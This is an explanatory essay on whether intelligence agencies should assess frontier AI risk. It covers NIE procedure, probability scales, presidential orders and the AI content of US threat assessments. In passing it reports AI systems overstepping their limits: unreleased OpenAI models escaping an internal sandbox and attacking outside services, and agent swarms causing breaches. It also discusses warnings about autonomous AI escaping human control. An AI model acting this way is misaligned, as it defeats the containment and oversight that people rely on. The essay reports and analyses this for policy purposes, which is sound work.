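# Should intelligence agencies assess the risks of frontier AI?

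## What is an intelligence assessment, and what would one of frontier AI risk cover?

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement by intelligence analysts on a question that a government cannot settle from established facts, such as whether a foreign state is building a weapon. The analysts state how likely they think something is and how much they trust the basis for that view, and they leave officials to decide what to do. Governments have long asked for assessments of armies, missiles and terrorist groups. Since 2024 they have also asked for more on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, most of which come from a few private firms. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence (DNI), to lead a new White House task force on AI (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).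 People disagree about whether intelligence agencies should judge the risks of these models, because the agencies developed mainly to study foreign states using secret sources, while many of the leading models are American products.

### From a priority to a finished product

An assessment starts with a decision about what to look for. In the United States, officials record that decision in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool in US intelligence, because officials use it to direct collection and allocate resources. Agencies will probably collect little new information on a subject that ranks low.

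Several agencies then gather material. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and has a large analytic staff. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign militaries, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage inside the country. Analysts also use satellite images and open sources such as foreign media and websites. These agencies and about a dozen others make up the intelligence community (IC). The DNI heads it through an office, ODNI, which Congress set up after the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 on the failures before the attacks. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) describes this history.

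Individual agencies produce most finished intelligence. When the government wants one view from the whole community, the National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body inside ODNI, is responsible for producing it. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the DNI appoints and may dismiss the council's members, who are senior analysts and outside experts, including some from the private sector. The council may also contract with specialists for a particular assessment. Its National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or a subject, can ask agencies for analysis and help set requirements for intelligence collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*.

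The council's most formal document is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 paper by the Congressional Research Service, describes how one is produced. The council circulates terms of reference that set out the main issues and who will draft what. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies review it, which can take a long time. The agency heads and the DNI then consider the text, and it goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. An agency that disagrees can have its view printed in the estimate, but the conclusions are the DNI's official position.

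John McLaughlin, who once ran the process, told the 9/11 Commission that negotiating a joint text waters down its judgements. Working quickly can also make an estimate worse. The council produced its 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in four weeks, at the urgent request of senators, and significant parts of it were wrong. Agencies disagreed about whether some aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the estimate did not make clear how uncertain the evidence was.

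The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is broader and looks less far ahead. Congress requires it, the NIC prepares it with the other agencies, and ODNI publishes an unclassified version. The latest edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), deals mainly with threats over the next year and has a short section on AI among its technology topics.

The Straits Times (2026), in *‘Little lily pads’*, carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed officials, that the CIA stopped co-authoring NIC assessments in 2025 after years as their main author, and that production slowed. An ODNI official replied that output had stayed close to "historic trendlines". In another version of the story, which Drudge Retort (2026) copied under the title *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an intelligence official said the CIA had recently begun to co-author some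 assessments again.

In Britain, a central staff called the Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the assessment, and the Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of senior representatives from across government, reviews and endorses it. The head of the staff also chairs the committee. Policy departments therefore help approve the British assessment, whereas only intelligence officials approve the American estimate. The Joint Intelligence Organisation covers emerging technology, as well as health security and climate change. It describes analysis as fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together, and assessment as understanding the whole picture even when pieces are missing.

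### Likelihood and confidence

After the 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress ordered ODNI to see that finished intelligence met proper standards. ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and rewrote it in *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine rules of craft, under which analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate information from assumption, weigh alternative explanations, say when a judgement has changed, and make hard judgements even when they might be wrong. According to the directive, weighing alternatives matters most for uncertain trends and for unlikely events with very large effects, both of which are common in frontier AI.

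Analysts must express likelihood using a fixed set of terms, each of which stands for a range of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out Britain's own scale.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
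| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The American and British scales look alike, but the same word can cover different ranges. "Unlikely" can mean a chance as high as 45 percent on the American scale but only about 35 percent on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its bands, so it has no term for a chance of exactly half. The UK government prefers words to figures because few intelligence judgements rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look more precise than it is.

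Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, while confidence describes how sound and stable the grounds for that estimate are. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can give heads a "roughly even chance" with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams may also give either one a "roughly even chance" of winning, but with low confidence, because one good tip would change the estimate. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Because AI changes so fast, confidence in assessments of it would tend to be lower.

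American analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. That rule came after senior readers complained that they could not tell the two apart. The National Intelligence University (2024), the intelligence community's own college, found that agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels measure and that analysts seemed to fall back on "moderate" for most products. Its paper used information up to April 2019. In an invented example, the paper says analysts could plausibly judge that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and hold that view with moderate confidence. But it would be nonsense for them to judge that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and have low confidence in this, since nobody with weak grounds can be nearly sure. "Moderate confidence" in an American assessment is therefore best read together with the reasons that follow it.

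### Evaluations, forecasts and policy advice

People who work on AI use "assessment" for several things that an intelligence analyst would keep apart. One is a model evaluation, a technical test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might set a model a hundred software flaws to find and count how many it finds. The result applies to that model under those conditions, and it cannot show whether a foreign intelligence service plans to steal the model or whether a company will connect it to sensitive systems. An analyst can use the result as one piece of evidence, much as a missile analyst uses data from a test flight.

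A forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a certain date, and the forecaster need not explain it. Many intelligence assessments contain forecasts, but analysts must also give their reasons, assumptions and alternatives, and they can assess past events. For example, the best-known judgement in the 2007 estimate on Iran, made with high confidence, was that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

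An intelligence assessment may not give policy advice. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape a judgement to support a particular policy, although they are supposed to explain what their findings imply. An analyst may write that stricter chip export controls would probably slow a Chinese developer by some months, but not that the government should impose them. Clayton oversees the analysts and also chairs a task force that makes policy on their subject. According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), the task force is looking at how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

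### Three kinds of risk and three questions

"AI risk" covers dangers that differ in their source and in who holds the evidence. One is foreign capability, meaning what other states and their firms can build and do with AI. Clayton had this in mind when he told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant technical capability (Frudd 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, The Epoch Times).

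Foreign misuse or theft means foreign actors stealing, copying or harmfully using models, including domestic ones. Frudd's article gives an example of both misuse and theft. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that the Iranian regime had used them to track US Navy ships. In October 2026, prosecutors accused a software engineer at OpenAI, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in an office where staff held confidential meetings. The accusation alone does not prove that the engineer did this or that any state was involved.

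The remaining kind is risk from the technology itself, whoever built the model: accidents, loss of human control, or misuse by anyone. Frudd mentions a series of breaches by swarms of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), a kind of incident that can happen without a foreign adversary. After the breaches, some industry leaders called for slower development.

A single question for each kind makes the differences easier to follow:

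1. The matching question, on foreign capability: will a Chinese developer match the best US models within a year?
2. The theft question, on foreign misuse or theft: will a foreign state steal the weights of a leading US model within a year? The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model.
3. The control question, on risk from the technology itself: will a US-built model act outside its authorization within a year and cause serious harm?

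All three questions need more precise wording before an analyst could answer them. "Match" might mean equal scores on a range of independent tests, and the analyst would have to say whether models that firms have built but not released count. "Serious harm" needs a threshold, such as injury to people or damage above a stated sum. The kinds of question can also overlap. A state that steals model weights improves its own capability at once, so the answer to the theft question affects the answer to the matching question.

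The matching question is also difficult because half of it concerns the United States. NIEs deal with foreign developments and do not directly compare American capabilities with foreign ones, a comparison that specialists call a net assessment. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of the problems this can cause. In late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that the coming Gulf War would last six months or more, with many casualties, and several senators voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground war ended in days. A former Senate staff member said afterwards that the intelligence committee had never received information on US forces and did not know, for instance, that stealth aircraft would take part. An analyst who knew Chinese laboratories well but American ones only from press releases would be in a similar position.

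The control question fits the usual pattern of an intelligence assessment least, because it may not involve a foreign state and the law on what agencies may collect at home is directly relevant to it. Its subject alone would not rule out an assessment, since the published estimates listed on ODNI's *Mission Integration* page include one on the effects of COVID-19 and one on climate change.

### A mock key judgement

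Estimates open with key judgements, which are short paragraphs that give the main findings. The example below, which answers the matching question, is invented and is not evidence about the actual state of Chinese AI.

> *This example is invented.* We assess that a developer based in China is unlikely to match the best US AI models on a broad range of independent tests within the next 12 months. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because several sources agree on the performance of released Chinese models, but we have little reporting on unreleased ones. We assume that Chinese developers' access to advanced chips will not change greatly. A large new supply of chips, or the theft of a leading US model, would lead us to judge a match more likely. One agency judges the chance of a match to be roughly even because it expects faster gains in training efficiency.

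"Unlikely" here means a chance between 20 and 45 percent. A separate sentence gives the confidence level and the reason for it, and the main assumption is explicit, so readers can challenge it. The dissent shows what the agencies disagree about, which compromise wording would have hidden.

To write this honestly, the analysts would need scores for Chinese and American models on the same tests, preferably run by someone other than the developers. They would need an estimate of how many advanced chips the leading Chinese firms can use, including any they rent abroad or obtain through smugglers. Human sources or intercepted messages might show what those firms have trained but not yet released. The analysts would also need to know what American firms hold back, and would depend on the firms to tell them. An earlier directive, from 2007, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, concedes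 more generally that the IC will seldom have all the expertise its customers want and must seek it from businesses, universities and others.

Foreign intelligence services hold some of the evidence on the theft question, and American agencies already try to learn those services' orders and targets. The FBI and the AI companies' security teams hold the rest. To answer the control question, analysts would need model evaluations, the companies' records of incidents and near misses, and details of what each model has permission to do. Nearly all of that is held by the companies or the government bodies that test their models.

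## What have intelligence agencies been asked to say about AI since 2024, and what have they said?

Since 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have each given the US intelligence community written orders about AI, and both told it to look abroad. Biden's order mostly concerned the theft question, while Trump's is closer to the matching question. In the passages that direct intelligence work, neither president asked for a judgement on the control question, about US-built models that act outside their authorization. The agencies' published assessments have dealt mainly with foreign states, although in 2026 the DNI began to mention machines that act on their own.

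### Biden's order: protecting American AI

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25, which gave ODNI two tasks. One was to review the government's intelligence priorities, including the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, within 90 days. ODNI had to do this with the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Biden wanted changes that would improve "identification and assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the United States AI ecosystem" and to closely related industries, such as chip design and production.

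ODNI also had 180 days to "identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain", working with five government departments. A critical node is a point on which much of the rest of the chain depends, such as a factory that makes most of the world's supply of a component. ODNI had to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise these nodes. The agencies then had to keep working to reduce the risks, within the law.

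Biden justified both tasks by saying that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security goals. He named research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that competitors had used before. He was also concerned about technical material that would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate, and told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to it.

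Biden's order concerned foreign threats, but analysts could not have carried it out by studying foreign countries alone. To identify the chip designer or data centre whose failure would do the most damage, they would have needed to know how American companies depend on one another. The companies know this best, and some would have had commercial reasons not to share it.

Biden did recognise that AI could cause harm without a foreign enemy. He wrote that harmful outcomes "could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lacked protections, and he listed accidents among the risks of current and future models. But he put the Department of Commerce in charge of voluntary, unclassified safety tests, including tests of how far a model can act on its own. He also asked his chief economic adviser to assess the American AI industry's competitive advantage. That adviser could recommend policies,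 which intelligence analysts may not do. So economists were to assess the strength of American firms, which is one part of the matching question, and testers were to gather much of the evidence for the control question.

Both deadlines fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so his administration inherited the tasks. The 90-day deadline was 22 January and the 180-day deadline was in April.

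### Trump's order: studying foreign AI

Trump rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, replacing the memorandum with NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). Most of the new document is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, but section 4(e) requires the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", along with AI applications, uses, governance and policies that threaten national security, economic security or American competitiveness.

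Trump's order is broad. He defined the "AI technology stack" to include chips, data centres, cloud services, data, models, security measures and applications, so an analyst could study a Chinese chip factory, a model trained on its chips, and a foreign army's use of that model. The order also covers governance, which is more unusual. A foreign law that forced American companies to reveal how their models work might qualify as a threat, and so might an international campaign for rules that favour Chinese suppliers.

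The list probably covers only foreign threats. In the sentence after the list, Trump tells the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the DNI's findings with allies "to address these threats", which makes most sense if the threats come from abroad. The word "foreign" comes only before "AI technologies", so the rest of the list could be read to include American applications and policies, but that reading is strained.

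Since Biden's order, the emphasis has moved from foreign spies who want American AI to the AI that foreign countries already have. Trump dealt with theft in a separate task, which gave the DNI and other officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure their technology. These may include exchanges of threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and joint exercises in which teams attack a system to find its weaknesses. He specifically mentioned distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers without permission. This can copy some of the other model's abilities without stealing its weights.

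Four of the six tasks in that section have deadlines of 90 or 120 days. The order to prioritize foreign AI has no deadline, so Congress and outside observers have no set date for asking whether the DNI has carried it out.

Trump also required the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. The DNI must help write a joint strategy for managing the risks of these systems, but does so as the head of agencies that use AI. These provisions would not cover an AI agent that went wrong inside a private laboratory unless the agencies depended on it.

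Neither order forbids analysts from studying American models or accidents. But agencies have limited staff, and an order that names foreign AI gives a manager a good reason to assign the next analyst to China. The rankings in the priorities framework are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much effort the agencies redirected. The White House task force that Clayton has led since October 2026 could ask for broader assessments.

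Congress has shown more interest in how the agencies use AI than in their assessments of it. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) included seven sections on AI in the intelligence bill it put forward in May, which is still only a proposal. The section headings mention the use of AI to support targeting, the labelling of AI outputs, standards for the agencies, and research on inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows without anyone intending it to. None mentions an assessment of frontier models.

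### AI in the Annual Threat Assessments

The ATA is the best public record of what the agencies have concluded. Its structure has changed each year since 2024, which affects what it can include. The 2024 edition, from ODNI, has chapters on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, followed by a part on problems that cross borders. That part includes sections on "Disruptive Technology", environmental change, and digital authoritarianism, meaning governments' use of technology to watch and control people.

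ODNI arranged its whole 2025 Annual Threat Assessment "by actor or perpetrator". It covers drug traffickers, terrorists and other criminals first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and has no section for technology. Analysts could still describe what China does with AI, but they had no obvious place for a danger without a perpetrator.

ODNI released the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026), and Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee the same day. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes three broad categories in the document: the homeland, technological challenges, and a varied group of other threats. AI and quantum computing come under technological challenges.

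The table counts every sentence that mentions AI or large language models (AI that produces text) in the China chapters of the 2024 and 2025 editions, which are similar in form, and in all of Gabbard's prepared statement on the 2026 edition. The counts give a rough idea of which risks the agencies chose to discuss in public.

| Text | Sentences on AI | Foreign capability | Foreign misuse or theft | Risk from the technology itself | Too general to sort |
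|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 assessment, China chapter | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 assessment, China chapter | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, DNI's prepared statement | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The zeros for 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence, since a chapter about China is unlikely to cover accidents in American laboratories. The 2026 statement covers the whole world, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. Some sentences could also go in a different column. For example, one of Gabbard's sentences about AI in war appears under foreign capability, but it names no country, so a reader could take it as a warning about weapons in general and move it to risk from the technology itself.

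### What the agencies have concluded about China

In 2024, most of the AI material in the China chapter described plans and spending. Analysts listed AI among five fields Beijing was prioritizing. They reported that a state-owned enterprise had signalled it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI. They also wrote that the Chinese military was researching AI for missile guidance, finding and identifying targets, and autonomous systems, and that China was rapidly improving its use of AI in intelligence work.

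A year later the analysts were more definite about China's ambitions, judging that it "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They described a boom in generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, with many new Chinese models appearing quickly. They wrote that Chinese firms already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance.

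The high likelihood in that judgement is that China has the strategy, and the analysts gave no probability that it would succeed. On the matching question, they described China's aims and some of its strengths, but they did not compare the best Chinese language models with the best American ones or estimate the gap.

Counting chips would be an obvious way to estimate that gap, because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models. Both chapters discuss China's progress with 7-nanometre chips, a fairly advanced type, and the difficulty of making them well and in quantity without the most advanced printing machines. But they describe these as chips for cryptocurrency mining and mobile phones, and neither chapter estimates how many AI chips Chinese developers have.

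By 2026 the public language was stronger. In her statement, published as ODNI (2026), Gabbard called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and repeated the 2030 aim. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), analysts wrote in the assessment itself that China was driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. They also wrote that progress by other powers was challenging America's economic competitiveness and security advantages. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads this as a change in how the United States describes technological rivalry, with AI, quantum computing and advanced chips now treated as the main components of national power.

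Few people would dispute that China is the most capable competitor. The public version also includes what China aims to do and by when, but not whether it is three months or three years behind. The classified version may have an estimate that ODNI left out to protect sources.

AI on the battlefield is the newest part of the 2026 material. Analysts wrote that AI had influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, which they called "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare", according to Defense One. Gabbard added in her statement that AI could help to design weapons. She did not name the conflicts or the armies, so it is unclear whether she meant adversaries, allies or American forces. Defense One reports that in the 2025 edition, analysts had linked battlefield AI to Russia, whose forces were using it to counter drones.

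### Misuse, and what disappeared in 2026

The agencies' account of misuse has changed most clearly on propaganda. In 2024 analysts wrote that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations and that Russia might use it to reach Western audiences. They expected governments to use intrusive technologies, including generative AI, to repress people beyond their borders. At that year's hearing, according to Defense One, a senior State Department intelligence official said generative AI would make it easier for actors with few resources to interfere in elections. William Burns, then the director of the CIA, said threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire attacks by individuals.

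The 2025 edition reported that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up divisions among Americans over drug use, immigration and abortion. Analysts also judged that the Chinese military "probably" planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and support networks that carry out attacks.

Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in election interference, disinformation or the spread of autocracy in the 2026 assessment or at the hearing. It linked this to the Trump administration's wider record, including closing a key office at the State Department and pressuring social media companies to stop moderating content. That explanation is plausible, but the 2025 edition still had the news anchors, and ODNI published it two months after Trump took office. Analysts may have drafted much of that edition before the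 new officials settled in, however. The reason may also be editorial, since the 2026 edition had a different structure. An outsider cannot choose between these explanations without seeing the drafts. Still, it would be hard to argue that the subject had become unimportant. Defense One notes that the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, was warning about AI and "cognitive warfare" in the same week.

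Cyberattacks received more attention in 2026. Gabbard said that AI would "likely" accelerate cyber threats and that both attackers and defenders would use it to work faster. Her example was an August 2025 extortion operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool against government, healthcare, emergency and religious organisations in several countries. Defense One described the operation as run by China, but her prepared text does not name a country. If an extortion gang acted without a government behind it, the case could belong under the risk of misuse by anyone.

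The China chapters contain surprisingly little about the theft of AI models, given Biden's 2024 order. The 2025 analysts wrote that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies on three continents, and that Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80 percent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021. Both figures cover technology in general, and neither chapter addresses whether anyone had stolen a model's weights or was likely to.

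### Do the agencies treat AI itself as a danger?

They have done so briefly, and most directly in 2026. The 2024 edition came close in places. Its foreword describes AI and biotechnology as advancing rapidly and predicts that combining different sciences will "probably" lead to further breakthroughs. Elsewhere, Defense One reports, analysts raised the possibility that AI could help people develop new chemical weapons. That is a risk from the technology itself, since anyone might misuse a model this way, but it still requires a person who wants a weapon.

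Gabbard's 2026 statement includes a different risk, that a machine could itself cause harm without a foreign government having built it or given it orders. After describing AI as a defining technology, she said it would be critical for humans to stay in control, in "all domains", of how people use it and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

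She then said that using AI at scale, across all its uses, poses risks regardless of who wins the race. The printed text reads "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", but she seems to have meant "does not".

These are the only two sentences in the statement on risk from the technology itself, and they are hard to use as intelligence judgements. Gabbard gave no likelihood, since "may" is not a term on the analysts' scale, and did not say which machines she meant, what they might do or by when. Saying that it is critical to keep humans in control is also closer to a policy goal than to an assessment. According to Defense One, the assessment itself contains a warning about autonomy in war and a call for careful human engineering before armed forces deploy such systems widely. This is narrower than "all domains" and leaves out the company laboratories where the most capable models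 first run.

A sceptic might say the agencies were right to stop there, because they had no special knowledge of how models behave. Others could answer that a danger serious enough for the DNI to mention to senators deserves at least a rough probability. The second view seems stronger the more the agencies could have drawn on tests and incident reports from elsewhere. If they could not, a probability would have added false precision to a reasonable concern.

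### Warnings from allies

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke earlier and more explicitly. In his annual threat speech in October 2025, its director general, Ken McCallum, described how terrorists and hostile states already used AI, then raised a possible future risk from autonomous AI systems that might escape human oversight and control. He said he was not predicting the plot of a Hollywood film and was generally optimistic about technology. But he thought MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, should already be thinking about the problem.

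McCallum's speech shows that the head of a security service considers the control question part of his organisation's business, even when no foreign state is involved. This goes beyond what the two American orders ask for. That view may come more easily to MI5, which works mainly inside the UK, than to the CIA, which works abroad. The speech is not an intelligence assessment, because McCallum gave no likelihood and set out no evidence, and nobody had to record a dissent.

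In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on AI that gave a timeline of months. A change that close would fall within the year that each Annual Threat Assessment mainly covers, so American analysts could not leave it to longer-term studies.

### What the public cannot see

Several documents that would help answer this question are secret. Biden attached a classified annex to NSM-25 that covered, among other things, countering adversaries' use of AI. Trump promised one for NSPM-11 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Officials can issue a classified annex without announcing it, so a lack of news would not show that they missed the deadline. An annex could also give the intelligence agencies further tasks, including some on American-made models.

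Biden's order did not require ODNI to publish its review of priorities or its list of weak points in the supply chain, and no public version of either is known. There would be good reason to keep the list secret, since a saboteur could use it to choose targets.

The ATA is the public part of a larger body of work. In both 2024 and 2025 the NIC ended the foreword by offering more information "in a classified setting", so the President and the congressional committees may have read much more about AI than the few sentences in the table. If the NIC has written a National Intelligence Estimate on frontier AI, it has not released it, and the agencies would not normally disclose that it existed. The public sentences are much better evidence of what ODNI was willing to say openly than of what its analysts believe.

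## What could an intelligence assessment add to what is already published?

Clayton's White House task force has already sought an assessment of AI risk from outside the intelligence agencies. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that after its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, the task force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The council will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". That last topic comes closer to the control question than anything in Biden's or Trump's orders to the agencies. Clayton could still ask the NIC, which works for him, for an assessment. Whether he should depends on what its analysts could tell him that he cannot learn from science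 advisers or read for himself.

### What a decision-maker can already read

The nearest public equivalent to an intelligence estimate is the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it, about 100 experts contributed, and some 30 governments and several international bodies nominated its advisory panel. The experts reviewed published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Like intelligence analysts, they reported disagreements and left policy to governments. But they did not rate the main risks on a common scale of likelihood, and they noted that experts differ widely on loss of control. They also relied on public evidence, and a panel that dozens of governments helped to choose would find it awkward to judge whether one of those governments plans to steal a model.

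When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, which usually gives test results for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks, and describes the model's behaviour and safeguards. A card is often the best public evidence on a single model, but the company selling the model writes it and chooses most of the tests. Cards also contain little about models that companies use only internally. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out in a 2026 report that companies have no legal duty to disclose most of what they know about using AI to do AI research. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox (a closed test environment) and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose such an incident.

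Government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI do not sell AI models. Their published evaluations cover particular skills of particular models, but not how likely anyone is to use those skills to cause harm.

Surveys and forecasts do supply probabilities. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, and a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. This shows how worried people in the field are, but unlike the drafters of an intelligence estimate, they did not work from a shared body of evidence. Forecasters often extend a trend. IFP cites a simple model by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI does over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested full automation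 of this work by 2028.

### Who has asked for more

Many people have urged governments to understand advanced AI better, but very few have asked for an intelligence estimate. Much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) testified for the think tank RAND before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. He argued that AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, or shift the balance of power more gradually as armies adopt it. It might also teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, or act independently enough to count as a player in world affairs, and the race to build it might itself cause instability. He asked the government to learn the current state of the technology, look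 for military uses, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. An intelligence assessment could help the government learn the state of the technology and plan for contingencies, but he did not specify one.

The day after Mitre's testimony, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota called on governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, including a company or state building AI far beyond human ability within five years.

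The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) came out of a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Its options include threat models and regular wargames by ODNI, the Pentagon and other agencies. It also proposes a government-wide hub, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, funded both this work and the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent evidence of demand.

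The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive. He thought it could reshape intelligence work and national security, and the CIA wanted to avoid being surprised. He described what the agency intended to watch but did not estimate what would happen.

Representatives Eugene Vindman and August Pfluger introduced a bill in December 2025 that asks for an NIE on Chinese AI systems. U.S. Congress' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025) would give the DNI 180 days to deliver it. The estimate would cover biases built into the systems, their training data and intended uses, and the risks of their spread around the world. It would also recommend ways to counter malign uses, which fits badly with Directive 203's ban on policy advice. The bill does not mention American models or loss of control. As of May 2026, AIP's tracking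 page, *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025*, listed no action since the bill's introduction.

Other lawmakers have given similar work to different departments:

- The South China Morning Post reported on a draft House spending bill for the 2027 financial year that would require the State Department to assess China's AI within 180 days. The department would have to compare Chinese progress towards self-improving AI with that of American systems, which is very close to the matching question.
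- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the Department of Energy the job of evaluating loss of control and the prospect of superintelligence, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk.
- Negotiators on the 2026 defence bill included a Pentagon committee of senior leaders to study the military implications of AGI, as described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

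The section on exports is the closest the Senate's intelligence bill comes to requesting an estimate. It would require the DNI to analyse the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

There is also little written opposition to an estimate on advanced AI, probably because so few people have proposed one. The objections below are therefore the strongest that the evidence supports, whether or not anyone has used them to argue against an estimate.

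### One judgement from all the evidence

NIC analysts could combine published tests and company records with whatever the agencies collect secretly abroad. A sceptic would reply that an estimate would merely repeat AI experts' disagreements in official language.

What an intelligence assessment could add depends on why published sources disagree. IFP describes conflicting evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its recent Mythos models started a faster trend, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The companies hold some of the evidence that could explain the difference, including how much research their models do and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Analysts who could compare this evidence across several companies might narrow the disagreement. Bengio's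 experts could not make that comparison because they worked from published research.

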